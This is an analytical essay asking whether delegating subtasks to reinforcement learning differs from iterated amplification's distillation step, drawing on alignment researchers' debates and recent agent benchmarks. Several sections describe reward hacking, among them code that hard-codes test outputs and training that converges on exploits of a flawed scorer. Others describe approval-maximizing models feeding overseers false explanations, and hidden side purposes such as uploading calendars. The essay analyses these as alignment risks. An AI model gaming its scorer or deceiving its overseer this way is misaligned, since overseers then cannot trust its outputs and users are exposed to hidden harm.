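# Does Delegating to Reinforcement Learning Differ in Kind from the Distillation Step of Iterated Amplification?

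## Iterated amplification, distillation and the delegated learner

Iterated amplification is a method for training AI systems on tasks too large for one person to do or judge. Paul Christiano developed it as an approach to AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want, and first tested it in 2018 while at OpenAI. The method alternates between two steps. In amplification, a person works through a problem with the help of many copies of the current model, which is slow but should give better answers than the model gives alone. In distillation, a new model learns to give answers of similar quality quickly. The new model then helps the person in the next round.

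OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) motivates the method by the need for a training signal. For some tasks a program can compute the signal, like the score in a game of Go. For others people supply it, by doing the task themselves or by judging the result. But nobody can check the whole design of a city's transit system, or every detail of a large computer network's security. The common substitute is a proxy that is easy to measure, such as user-reported satisfaction. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, note that a model that maximizes this proxy may learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings. Iterated amplification instead builds a signal for the large task from small pieces, assuming that a person can split the task and do the smallest pieces unaided.

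### The loop

For example, a person, H, might use copies of the current model, A, to write a program that reads a list of appointments, merges the ones that overlap, and passes a set of tests. H asks one copy to list awkward inputs, such as an empty list or two appointments that touch at the same minute. Other copies write the sorting and merging steps. H puts the pieces together and has another copy check the assembled code for mistakes. H and the copies of A together form the amplified system, Hᴬ, which may need an hour where A needs a second. Distillation then trains a successor, A⁺, on the work of Hᴬ, so that A⁺ can write such a program in one go. In the next round H works with copies of A⁺, and so on. Hᴬ is called the overseer because it provides the training signal.

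The first round does not need a competent model, because A starts out random, H ignores its useless answers, and A⁺ learns what H can do alone. After that, the group of people the model imitates can grow quickly. A reader commenting under Ajeya Cotra's *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a summary of the scheme, worked out that if H always consults two copies of the model, the group has 2ⁿ − 1 people after n rounds (one, then three, then seven). This assumes perfect copying, which real training does not achieve.

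Christiano and colleagues ran the loop on five toy problems. In one, the model sees a permutation σ of up to 64 elements and must work out where an element ends up after k applications. The decomposition uses the identity σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)). For example, the system can find where 32 applications lead by finding where 16 lead, then where another 16 lead from there. A hard-coded procedure stood in for H, and a second network learned to predict its decisions, so the procedure had to answer only 6,000 to 24,000 queries per problem. The main model learned by supervised learning from the questions and answers that the amplified system produced. It learned almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. The loop can therefore run without being given correct answers. The experiments don't show whether people can split up real tasks, because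 the experimenters already knew how to split each problem.

The closest relative of iterated amplification is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. Its network proposes moves, a tree search uses the network many times to find better moves, and training teaches the network to predict what the search will settle on. The search has an external objective, winning the game, whereas iterated amplification has no external objective, and what counts as a good program is implicit in how H splits the job and combines the answers. A learner trained on test results would reintroduce an external objective.

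### HCH and the opaque model

If every distillation were perfect, the loop would approach an ideal called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). In the post of that name, Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2018) defines it using a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on down a tree.

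The recursion ends only if each Hugh passes on easier questions than the one he received and answers directly once a question is easy enough. If every Hugh forwards his question unchanged, the chain never ends and produces no answer. In the discussion, paulfchristiano conceded that where questions can go round in circles, a class of solutions fits the definition, and someone would have to do the work of ruling out the bad ones. Another commenter asked what a tree of ten levels could do if each person had one day and ten queries. Christiano guessed that it could get from no calculus to roughly general relativity, at least if the people in it could also pass each other pointers to material they had not read. The commenter doubted this, since nobody becomes fluent in calculus in a day. But such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work (1 + 10 + … + 10⁹), or three million years, and it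 is hard to have intuitions about that much work.

No model in the loop resembles HCH internally. The record of what Hᴬ did shows the question, the subquestions, their answers and the final program, but distillation discards this structure. Christiano and colleagues expect that the trained model will generally not mirror the decomposition, and may use shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. They count this as an advantage, since solving a problem in independent pieces can be much less efficient. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, likewise describes distilled models as "general RL agents with no HCH-like constraints on their cognition". Each round therefore ends with an opaque network, meaning that one can check its outputs but not read off its reasons. Even the record of Hᴬ is readable only at the top level, because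 an opaque model also produces the answers to the subquestions.

Opacity alone cannot distinguish distillation from delegation, because iterated amplification also requires the overseer to consult networks that nobody fully understands.

### Reinforcement learning and the three signals

Christiano accepts opaque models because he wants safe systems that can compete with ordinary reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a model attempts a task, a scorer gives the attempt a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Nobody has to show the model a good answer, as long as the scorer can recognize one. This works well for software. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training in which a model attempts each software problem 64 times, with up to 200 turns per attempt, in an environment that executes the code. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026)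 reports that RL alone, on about 6,000 training examples, raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues.

A safe method that produced much weaker systems than the unsafe one would probably lose out to it, most obviously in an arms race between countries, which is one of Zhu's scenarios. Cotra thinks it is reasonable to expect similar running costs, because a distilled model is just another network with an unusual training history. She leaves the cost of training open. The wish to compete also makes delegation tempting, because if plain RL beats anything the team can work out for some subtask, an overseer that doesn't use it falls behind.

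Distillation and delegation both need a training signal, and there are three options. Imitation training raises the probability that A⁺ would write the same appointments program that Hᴬ wrote. The tests matter only if Hᴬ ran them while writing it. If Hᴬ forgot to handle appointments that touch, A⁺ will learn the same mistake.

In approval training, A⁺ writes its own program and Hᴬ rates it, say from 0 to 1, with the rating serving as the reward. Hᴬ can take its time over the rating. For example, one copy of A can trace the code on odd inputs while another works out what a suspicious line is for, and Hᴬ may also run the tests and look at the results. A⁺ may well write a program that Hᴬ would never have written, provided Hᴬ rates it highly.

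Outcome training skips reading the program. It runs the program against the tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. A decent program earns 1, but so does one that merges nothing and just recognizes the twelve test inputs and prints the expected outputs. The second program is an exploit, meaning that it scores highly because of a flaw in the scorer and not because it is good.

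Cotra makes a similar distinction between "narrow" RL, which rewards the model's choices according to how reasonable they look to the overseer, and "broad" RL, which rewards their eventual consequences. She places imitation at one end of a range, with the lowest risk and the tightest limit on capability, and broad RL at the other. The boundary can blur in practice, because an overseer that gives full marks to any code that passes the tests, without reading it, is training on outcomes even if the method is called narrow RL.

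### The delegated run

Suppose the overseer now needs several hundred programs of this sort for a calendar service. Hᴬ could work through them one at a time, or it could use a delegated RL run to train a specialist model, R. To do this, it chooses a starting model and a scorer, in this case a suite of tests for each program, and launches RL against that scorer. After training, Hᴬ consults R much as it consults copies of A. It sends R a specification, gets a program back, and builds the program into its own answer. At the end of the round, distillation trains A⁺ on answers that R helped to produce, so R's mistakes can pass to A⁺.

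Something close to this already happens. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar et al., 2026) gave AI agents a base model, a target benchmark, one GPU and ten hours, and let them choose the training method. Every agent relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). Only the Claude models added RL, always as a second stage. Sonnet 4.6 did so in 33% of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%. The agents that used RL trained on outcomes, with rewards they wrote that simply checked the final answer against the correct one.

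The best agent in that study scored 23.2%, against 51.1% for the official instruction-tuned models. Agents have improved since. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on an updated version of the benchmark. They also supplied workflow guidance and pre-downloaded data, so the gain may not come entirely from the model. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) includes a task that permits only RL. The agent has 12 hours and four GPUs to turn GLM-4.7-Flash into a coding agent, and must build most of the training system itself. Fixed verifiers for 655 training tasks supply the reward, and the final score depends partly on 100 software problems that the agent never sees.

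In these delegated runs, a single agent takes the place of the amplified system. It submits the trained model for scoring, whereas an overseer in iterated amplification would go on to consult the model. In *Singularity-Bench*, the agent also does not choose the scorer.

Iterated amplification can already use RL as its distillation method, which is easy to confuse with a delegated run. Christiano's *Iterated Amplification* presents the scheme as a general outline in which different algorithms can be used, and William_S's *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (2019) spells out the RL version, where the goal is to find the answer that the amplified overseer would approve of most. In that version, RL produces A⁺, the general assistant for the next round, and the reward is the overseer's rating. In a delegated run, RL produces R, a specialist that the overseer consults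 during its own work, and the reward comes from whatever scorer the overseer picked. If the overseer picks its own ratings, the two procedures are very similar. If it picks tests, it uses its judgment to choose them before the run begins and never judges the individual programs during training.

### Kind or degree

The delegated run and distillation both produce opaque models and may both use RL, and people can easily talk past each other about whether the remaining differences are "fundamental". To test whether the delegated run has risks that distillation doesn't, we can take an argument that distillation is safe, such as the induction in which each trustworthy overseer trains a trustworthy successor, and check whether it holds for the delegated run. The difference is one of kind if the argument fails at every strength of optimization, and one of degree if it fails only beyond some amount.

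Optimization strength is how far selection by a score moves a model from where it started. One measure is the number of candidates compared. Another is the KL divergence between the model's output distributions before and after training, which measures how much the two distributions differ. At zero strength, R is the starting model, so "any strength" must mean any strength above zero.

If the argument for distillation is that A⁺ does only what a trusted team would have done, then delegating to reinforcement learning differs from distillation in kind. An R trained on outcomes has no team's program to copy, and its first update already pushes it towards whatever passes the tests, so training it gently does not make the argument apply.

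Or suppose the argument is that the scorer's flaws are rare enough that training seldom finds them. This could also hold for a delegated run if it does little optimization. If the run keeps the best of four candidate programs, the winner is probably an honest solution, but if it keeps the best of ten million, on a problem where honest solutions are rarer than exploits, the winner is probably an exploit. Under this argument, delegation and distillation differ in degree, and the practical question is how much optimization is too much.

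The answer also depends on which version of distillation one starts from, and people disagree about which version is safe. The commenter who counted 2ⁿ − 1 people thinks the loop is safe if A⁺ imitates the overseer and unsafe if A⁺ maximizes a reward from the overseer. Zhu's account is nearly the reverse. In it, imitation mostly gives the new model a starting point, and most of the assurance comes from RL under an overseer that questions the model about its reasoning. If the commenter is right, the important distinction is between two ways of doing distillation, imitation and reward maximization, and a delegated run belongs with approval training in the second group. On Zhu's account, a run scored by tests alone lacks the main source of assurance, which is the overseer's questioning.

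## The argument that the two are the same process

The argument that the two are the same starts from Christiano's own plans, because in most of them distillation is already reinforcement learning. In March 2017 he outlined a loop for producing agents that are "benign", meaning roughly that they have no aims at odds with their users'. The loop uses model-free RL, in which an agent learns directly what to do instead of planning with an explicit model of its surroundings. Hᴬ's judgments are used to learn a reward function, and RL then trains A⁺ to score well on that function instead of copying answers written by Hᴬ.

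Under Christiano's cost estimate, the overseer would see very little of the training. He wrote that he would be happy if learning the reward function and making the result robust added 10% to the cost of ordinary RL, and if the overseer answered one query for every 10,000 attempts by the model. If each query costs 1,000 times as much as an attempt, that adds another 10% (0.01% × 1,000), for a total of 20%. At that rate, the learned reward function scores nearly all of A⁺'s attempts. An overseer that commissions R and gives it a test suite is in much the same position, since it puts its judgment into the scorer and is then mostly uninvolved.

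He also considered merging all the rounds into a single agent that trains while helping to define its own reward. This could settle into a bad equilibrium in which the agent manipulates the reward function and the manipulated function rewards it for doing so. As remedies, he suggested having H sometimes work without A or consult an older version of A. He therefore recognized that a learner could game its scorer during distillation, even without a delegated run.

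Two years later, readers were still unsure which version he meant. In the comments under a 2019 post by William Saunders (William_S), Christiano said that he usually names RL as the intended distillation procedure, except perhaps when he compares the scheme with AlphaGo Zero. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, did not see why anyone would want RL for this, since RL is useful when a reward arrives long after the actions that led to it, whereas here the overseer rates each answer immediately. Christiano replied that the model still has to write the answer one word at a time. Shah then restated the problem in RL terms: the state is the question plus the answer so far, each action adds a word, and every action gets zero reward except the last, which gets the overseer's rating.

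A delegated run on programming problems has the same structure. R writes code piece by piece, and the tests return one number at the end. A programmer can turn approval training into outcome training by replacing only the function that returns the number.

Imitation learning can also involve RL. In the same comments, Christiano said that by "imitation learning" he normally means something like inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the teacher's behavior and then trains the learner on it by RL. Shah agreed that this counts as a way of imitating. Richard Ngo, also an alignment researcher, has written that he is less convinced than he used to be that trustworthy imitation of people would avert many disasters, partly because the line between imitation learning and RL turned out to be blurrier than he had thought.

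This part of the argument seems right. Anyone who distills by RL cannot reject a delegated run merely because it uses RL, but they can still object to its scorer.

### AlphaZero as the model case

The argument becomes more ambitious when it also covers distillation by plain imitation. Its model case is AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero that plays chess and shogi as well as Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a network with two outputs: p, a probability for each legal move, and v, a prediction of the game's result. The network starts random. Before each training move, a tree search runs 800 simulations, using p to choose which moves to explore and v to evaluate the positions it reaches. The share of simulations that went to each move becomes a new set of probabilities, π, from which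 the program picks its move. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

Training then minimizes

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the network's parameters and the last term just keeps them small. The first term trains v to predict the result of the game. The second is an imitation term, at its lowest when p equals π. If the network gave two moves 50% each and the search spent 600 of its simulations on one and 200 on the other, this term pushes p towards 75% and 25%. It does not mention winning. Results of games reach p only indirectly, because they train v, v steers the search, and p copies the search.

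The next search starts from a better p and a better v, so its 800 simulations explore more promising lines and it chooses better moves, which p is then trained to copy. Training for chess took nine hours and 44 million games. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, then the strongest conventional chess engine, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest.

In the terms of iterated amplification, the search is the amplified system and p is the distilled model. Silver and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero, which has the same loop, as trained solely by reinforcement learning, while Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) says that both of the program's functions are trained by supervised learning. Both descriptions can be right, because the first covers the whole loop and the second covers a single step of it.

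Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, arrived at the loop independently and used both names themselves. They call their method, Expert Iteration, a new RL algorithm and also an extension of imitation learning. They tested it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their first expert was a tree search that played 10,000 simulated games per move, finishing each one with random moves and counting the wins. A network trained only to copy the search's choices ended up about as strong as the search, winning 87 of 162 games against it. They then let the network guide the search. The guided search beat the unguided one in 97% of games, whereas doubling the number of simulations without guidance gave a win rate of only 56%. (The network made each search about twice as slow, so the comparison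 is a fair one.)

In the basic version of Expert Iteration, the network learns by imitating the search, and only the search uses rewards. The loop as a whole still functions as an RL algorithm. Starting from the same network, it reached stronger play faster than REINFORCE, a standard RL algorithm that samples an output and makes it more likely in proportion to its reward. Expert Iteration's results also varied little between training runs.

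Later theory connects the two more closely. According to *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020), AlphaZero's search approximates the solution of an optimization problem. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) restates that problem as maximizing expected reward minus a KL penalty for departing from the network's own proposals. A network trained to imitate this search is therefore imitating a process that already approximately maximizes a reward, subject to that penalty.

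Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* originally used the comparison to make nearly the opposite point. It contrasts ordinary reinforcement learners, which need a reward function that faithfully tracks what people care about, with AlphaGo Zero, which repeats an improvement step until the step no longer changes anything. If someone found an improvement step that kept a policy aligned, the same loop would produce powerful and aligned systems. Christiano wrote that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world "wouldn't preserve alignment", but that letting a well-meaning policy think for longer might. On this view, whether the loop preserves alignment depends on the improvement step.

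Go is also an unusually easy test. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (AlexMennen, 2018) points out that people tend not to distinguish a Go program's alignment from its capability. The search optimizes for winning, which is also what its makers want. DeepMind (2017) could therefore advertise AlphaGo Zero as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". That would not be an obvious advantage in a system whose safety is supposed to come from resembling a team of people.

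AlphaZero's external objective also makes it more like the delegated run than like distillation. A commenter on Christiano's post noted that someone eventually wins the game, which keeps p tied to reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is in a real sense "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general.

### Putting the search inside amplification

Christiano stated the sameness claim most bluntly in 2018, in an exchange with the computer engineer Wei Dai. Dai asked how amplification could match RL at creative insight, as when someone thinks about a problem for weeks and then a solution comes to them, but they can't say how they found it. An RL agent could presumably learn to do this through enough trial and error. Amplification needs H to break the problem into parts, and H can't write down subquestions for a process that H has no access to.

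Christiano answered that if an RL agent can learn to be creative, amplification can too. Leaving alignment aside, the whole exponential search can happen inside the amplification step, "and then amplification is structurally identical to RL". The hard part is doing this without introducing malign optimization, in which the search finds something that works against the people who ran it.

Dai was confused because a team that tries every possibility should be exponentially slow, and RL isn't. Christiano pointed to AlphaZero, which also faces an exponentially large tree but only needs to search a small part of it in each round.

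Saunders added an example in which the task is to find a string of zeros and ones that satisfies some test. Each extra digit doubles the number of candidates, so there are 1,024 strings of length 10 and 1,048,576 of length 20. In the first round, the amplified system works only on problems of length 10 and tries every string. Distillation trains a model on the results, and the model learns which beginnings are hopeless. In the next round, the team can attempt length 20 with the model's help. If the model correctly rules out a quarter of the branches at every digit, an average of 1.5 branches remain instead of two, and the search ends with about 3,300 candidates (1.5²⁰) instead of about a million. Distillation then trains a new model on these results, and the team moves on to longer strings. The team thus avoids the full exponential search on long strings, provided that what the model learned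 on short ones still helps.

Dai thought it often wouldn't. In his counterexample, the string s has to fit a second string t, and the model has learned that the first digit of s nearly always matches the parity of t (whether t contains an even or odd number of ones). This heuristic halves the work on strings of length 10. When a copy of the model at the top of the team gets a problem of length 11, it splits the job in the obvious way, assigning one copy to find a solution that starts with 0 and another to find one that starts with 1. Both copies have learned the heuristic, but it doesn't help them because their first digit is already fixed. Each must go through 1,024 possibilities, so the team does 2,048 units of work, the same as brute force. The top copy could halve that work by applying the heuristic before splitting the job, but it can't read the heuristic because the network is opaque.

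Saunders replied by adding another kind of question. Before searching a branch, the caller asks the model how likely the search is to succeed there, and distillation trains the model to answer. If t has an odd number of ones, the model might give the branch starting with 1 a 95% chance and the other branch 5%. The caller searches the more likely branch first and usually stops there, so the search takes about 1,075 steps on average (1,024 plus a 5% chance of another 1,024). Always searching the 0 branch first would take 1,536 steps on average if both parities are equally common. The worst case is still 2,048 steps, and Saunders said that the trick improves only the average.

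This handles parity, but Dai asked about heuristics of other forms. The model might have learned to run some algorithm on t that produces a list of guesses and then check them in order, which a probability for each branch captures poorly. Saunders answered that only enough heuristics have to carry over to keep the search getting deeper. The first AlphaGo likewise learned only enough of what its human experts knew to guide the search. A capable model might also apply the algorithm directly to longer strings. Saunders wasn't sure that this settled the matter, and he conceded that over some range of ability an unaligned agent might solve problems that an aligned one couldn't.

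Saunders's repair works for some problems, but it weakens the defense of distillation by making the amplified system more like RL than it was before Dai objected. To keep pace with RL, the system now learns to estimate how likely a branch is to succeed and follows that estimate. AlphaZero's v estimates the same thing, a comparison Saunders made himself. The system can therefore go wrong in the same way as RL, by following an estimate that is too high.

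### Two updates with one limit

In his 2019 post, Saunders tried to show that the correspondence holds for any kind of question. He takes a question Y, a set D of possible answers, the current model M1, and its amplified version M2. For each answer X, he can ask M2 how well X answers Y. M2's reply is r(X), and p(X) is the probability that the model in training gives answer X.

His imitation update starts with X\*, the answer M1 gives. It then draws other answers X from D and replaces X\* with X whenever r(X) is higher than r(X\*). After a fixed number of draws, it follows the gradient ∇p(X\*) to make the final X\* more likely.

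His REINFORCE update draws a single X from the model's own distribution and follows

r(X) · ∇log p(X)

which pushes hard towards answers with high ratings and weakly towards answers with low ones.

Saunders says that with perfect distillation and infinite computation, both converge on the answer that maximizes the overseer's rating. If the imitation update keeps drawing, it eventually draws the best answer in D, which no later draw can displace, and training raises that answer's probability towards 1. REINFORCE raises the average rating, which is highest when all the probability is on the top-rated answer. Suppose that A⁺ writes a tidy appointments program 20% of the time, a clumsy but working one 30% of the time, and a broken one 50% of the time, and that Hᴬ rates them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. The average rating starts at 0.41. If either update runs for long enough, A⁺ ends up writing only the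 tidy program.

Formal work on RL supports him here. In *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020) prove that when rewards are positive, REINFORCE amounts to alternating between two operations. The first builds an improved policy by multiplying each output's probability by its reward and rescaling. In the example, this changes the probabilities from 20%, 30% and 50% to 44%, 44% and 12%, and raises the average rating from 0.41 to 0.67. The second fits the model to the improved policy by minimizing the KL divergence between them. REINFORCE takes only one gradient step of this fit before it builds the next improved policy. If the fit is exact, repeating both operations ten times raises the tidy program's share to 97%.

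The fitting step is effectively imitation, so RL itself improves a policy and then copies the improvement. But the copied policy is just the model's own output reweighted by a score, and no person or team has worked through the problem to produce it.

Dai and Shah both objected to the other half of Saunders's comparison. Dai asked why an imitator would look for X\* at all. If M2 only searches a little, perhaps because its designers are worried about safety, then a faithful imitation of M2 should also search only a little and give whatever answer M2 gives. Shah said that both updates sounded like RL. If r(X) is replaced with any reward function, the "imitation" update becomes a random search that trains on the best thing it has found, which is an ordinary RL method. To distill by imitation, one would instead run M2 on many questions, record its answers, and train the model on the question-answer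 pairs.

Saunders answered that he had in mind a human who may do anything, including search every possible output for the one with the highest rating, so imitating this human leads to the same result. He allowed that one might instruct the human to search less. His answer saves the claim by narrowing it to teams that maximize a score. Imitation copies whatever the team does, so a copy of such a team will also behave like something that maximizes a score.

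For approval training, Shah's objection supports the argument that the two are the same. If r(X) can be any reward function, it can be the fraction of tests that a program passes, and Saunders's second update, otherwise unchanged, then describes a delegated run.

The post even contains something like delegation. Saunders started by asking how using RL to train a model to pick good actions in Atari games would help the overseer judge actions. He answered that judging an action involves further questions, such as what information about its consequences would be most useful. RL can also train a model to answer that question, with the overseer rating how useful the information is. The overseer then uses these answers when it rates actions. The amplified system therefore routinely consults models trained by RL, although their rewards still come from the overseer's ratings and not from a measured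 result.

### The exploit in the limit

Dai also worried about the REINFORCE update itself. If M2 is flawed and gives some bad answer a very high rating, long training should eventually sample that answer. The update would then make the answer more likely to be sampled again, until the model gave it most of the time.

The appointments example shows how slowly this can start, and how repetition compounds a small flaw in the ratings. Suppose that once in a million tries A⁺ writes a program that doesn't work but fools Hᴬ into a rating of 1.0. After ten rounds of the exact procedure above, the exploit is still rarer than one in 70,000, and A⁺ looks excellent. But each round multiplies the exploit's odds against the tidy program by 1.0/0.9. In round 116 the exploit becomes more common than the tidy program, and by round 200 A⁺ writes almost nothing else.

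Saunders agreed with Dai and said that the problem occurs in both versions. If anything, his imitation update is more abrupt. It keeps the highest-rated answer, so the exploit becomes the target the first time it is sampled. If one in a million answers in D is such an exploit, the probability that a million draws will include at least one is about 63%.

He had two hopes for M2. One was that it could spend more computation on checking each answer as the number of answers grows. If a check wrongly passes one bad answer in a million, about a thousand out of a billion bad answers will get through. If it wrongly passes only one in a trillion, the chance that any of the billion get through is about 0.1%. This hope assumes that some finite amount of checking exposes every exploit. The other hope was to make M2 very strict, so that it rejects many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one. Saunders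 described both as IOUs.

Dai suggested using a quantilizer instead of maximizing the rating. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-rated fraction of a model's ordinary outputs, say the top 1%, which makes any one output at most 100 times as likely as before. The one-in-a-million exploit would then have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing on each try. Saunders's post had already recommended caution about how far RL moves a model from the original human demonstrations. Developers often limit that distance with a KL penalty. Limits of this kind work the same way whether an overseer or a test suite scores the outputs, which supports a difference in degree.

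Saunders's answer is a good reply to anyone who thinks distillation is safe because the overseer assigns the rewards. The overseer is also a scorer, and a long enough search will find its mistakes. The correspondence doesn't cover how easy those mistakes are to find, which is a separate question. For example, a program that recognizes the twelve test inputs would pass every test, but an overseer that read the code would probably notice the trick.

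### What the identity assumes

The argument requires unlimited computation. Real training has a finite budget, so its result depends on what a method finds first, and the two updates can produce different results. Saunders expected imitation to converge faster from good human examples, and to be less surprising because it would use only processes that people had demonstrated. REINFORCE could be faster where the examples are poor or hard to reproduce. In the Hex experiments, Expert Iteration and REINFORCE started from the same network and produced players of different strength.

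The proof that the two updates agree assumes unlimited computation. Under that assumption, both converge on the highest-rated answer, so if a flaw in the scorer gives a bad answer the highest rating, both converge on that answer. Unless the scorer has no such flaws, neither update would be safe to use where the proof applies. The proof does not apply at round ten, when A⁺ mostly writes tidy programs.

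The other assumption is that the amplified system searches by score, generating candidates and keeping the ones that score highest, as AlphaZero and the team that looks for binary strings do. In Christiano and colleagues' permutation experiment, the system instead built each answer from the answers to smaller questions and never compared two candidates, so there was no score for an exploit to inflate. H can split up the appointments program in a similar way. If A⁺ learns by imitating that work, it has no score to maximize, whereas someone must choose a score before launching a delegated RL run.

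## The argument that the training target makes the difference

Unlike a score, which rewards only what the scorer checks, a demonstration also conveys everything the demonstrator took for granted. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a persistent critic of Christiano's plans, found this the most interesting idea in those plans. In a 2018 critique, he described the "X-and-only-X" problem, in which a property X is easy to verify, but the developer wants an output optimized only for X, which is much harder to verify.

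In Yudkowsky's example, X is "this program solves a Rubik's Cube". A developer can run the program on scrambled cubes, count the moves, and train on the results. A program that also flickers the computer's memory in a pattern that transmits cellphone signals would still solve the cube and get full marks. Nobody can write a similarly simple loss function for "solves the cube and has no hidden side purpose", because there are too many possible side purposes to list. A careful team therefore has to solve new basic problems before it starts training, while a careless team can just use the cube test. Yudkowsky thought such difficulties could plausibly add two years to a project.

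A delegated run scored by tests has the same problem. A program that merges appointments correctly but also uploads every calendar to an outside server passes all twelve tests. Outcome training pushes R neither towards the upload nor away from it. In his replies to the critique, Christiano added that although RL selects only for X, it can produce a model that itself optimizes for some Y, and the model's outputs then serve both X and Y.

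Exact imitation avoids this problem. If a person would never hide a transmitter in a cube solver, an exact copy of that person won't either, even if nobody thought of transmitters in advance. Yudkowsky said explicitly that this isn't true of a reinforcement learner that maximizes the same person's approval. He thought approval training had the same problem as the rest of RL.

### How exact the copy must be

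Yudkowsky's doubts were about slightly inaccurate copies, and he thought the consequences depended on the kind of error. If the copy behaves exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, and everyone knows this for sure, most of the protection survives. If its outputs are only numerically close to Christiano's, a clever adversary can hide a lot in the difference. If the copy passes a Turing test, meaning that human judges can't tell it from a person, the protection is gone, since the copy could have any side purpose that the judges can't detect.

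He also argued that imitating someone exactly takes more ability than outperforming them. It is harder to build a Go program whose play scholars can't distinguish from that of Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, than to build one that beats him. People are far smarter than pocket calculators but still can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that could imitate people exactly would therefore already be very powerful, and its developers would have to trust it before it had helped them with anything.

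Christiano agreed with nearly all of this. He replied that perfect imitation would get around X-and-only-X, but he didn't think perfect imitation was plausible, and his plan had never depended on it. He meant to rely on a stronger overseer with some insight into the model's reasoning ("informed oversight"), and on finding situations where the model would behave badly before the model encountered them. If someone convinced him that either was impossible, he would mostly give up on the approach.

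Christiano had once considered a way to get faithful predictions out of models that nobody trusts. Developers would train a large and varied set of predictors, perhaps a million, look for questions on which they disagree, have a real person answer those questions, and discard the predictors that were wrong. By 2018 he had become quite pessimistic about this approach. Running a million predictors would also be far too slow unless someone found a shortcut, and he thought that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly make a project fail.

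Both men accepted that exact imitation would avoid a problem with reward maximization, but neither expected anyone to achieve it soon. Imitation training might still be preferable if its target is at least safe.

### What each objective aims at

Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, made that case in 2020 by asking what each kind of training would produce if it worked perfectly. He calls a loss function "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that reaches the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what its developers want. Real training never reaches that optimum, but Hubinger cares about it because better machine learning keeps pushing models towards it. A target that is fine at today's level of capability can diverge from what people want when models are optimized harder for it. This is less likely if the target is fine even at the optimum, though it can still happen on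 the way there.

In imitation training, the model M should answer every question q as the human H would answer it with M's help:

M(q) = Hᴹ(q)

The M that H consults satisfies the same equation, so it also answers as a human with M's help would. Expanding the equation repeatedly gives a tree of only humans, which is HCH.

In approval training, M should give the answer a that H, again with M's help, rates highest:

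M(q) = argmaxₐ r(a; q, Hᴹ)

H rates the answer with the help of M, which maximizes another human's ratings instead of copying a human. That human also has the help of a maximizer, so expanding the process gives a tree in which humans alternate with approval maximizers. The resulting answer is therefore not necessarily the one that HCH approves of most.

Suppose M submits an appointments program with a suspicious line, and H asks a copy of M whether the line is harmless. Under perfect imitation, H gets the answer a human team would give, but under perfect approval training, H gets whichever answer a human one level down would rate highest. If a smooth false explanation is rated higher than an awkward true one, H gets the false one and approves the program. Hubinger thinks this kind of gaming is extremely likely, since people already game each other's approval all the time.

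Hubinger considered one fix for approval training, in which H writes an answer before seeing M's and then rates how closely the two match. This would turn approval training into a manual form of imitation. He was skeptical because H still has to read M's answer to compare the two, and reading it could change how H thinks about the rating.

A commenter objected that no loss function is aligned at its optimum by Hubinger's definition, because for any model with perfect outputs there is another that first hacks the operating system and then gives the same outputs. Hubinger answered that he would count every channel through which a model can affect the world as part of its output. This answers the objection, but an actual imitation loss compares only text. Training then verifies X, that the text matches, while a hidden Y can again occur as a side effect of the computation.

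Researchers also disagree about how reassuring a tree of humans should be. Hubinger thinks there is a strong case that a large group of people with sensible instructions would be aligned. Yudkowsky worried that if good people operate the parts of a computation that none of them understands, their goodness can't affect the result. He imagined workers who each live for one day and can learn algebra in that time. He couldn't see how they would invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives, unless they mechanically ran a program that understood the subject when they didn't. Christiano replied that unaligned behavior comes from specific optimization in the system, and that the aim is to combine the workers in ways that don't add any such optimization.

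### The bar on search

Hubinger instructed the humans, among other things, not to run arbitrary programs. Saunders replied that the instructions have to forbid more, including searching through possible texts for the one that gets the most approval. If the humans may run such searches, some of the people in HCH are operating approval maximizers, and the tree that imitation aims at is no better than the one Hubinger rejected. This is the same loophole that made Saunders's two updates agree. Christiano had conceded this point to Yudkowsky, saying that aligned agents can carry out an unaligned optimization together, "and then we're back to square one".

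The two classes therefore differ only if someone writes down the restrictions and the team can still do useful work under them. Saunders expected this could take a lot of extra alignment research. Some versions of the scheme show each human only very small messages, so that no single manipulative input can corrupt the team. Dai thought it unclear how such a team could do anything complex except by running programs it doesn't understand, which Hubinger's instructions rule out.

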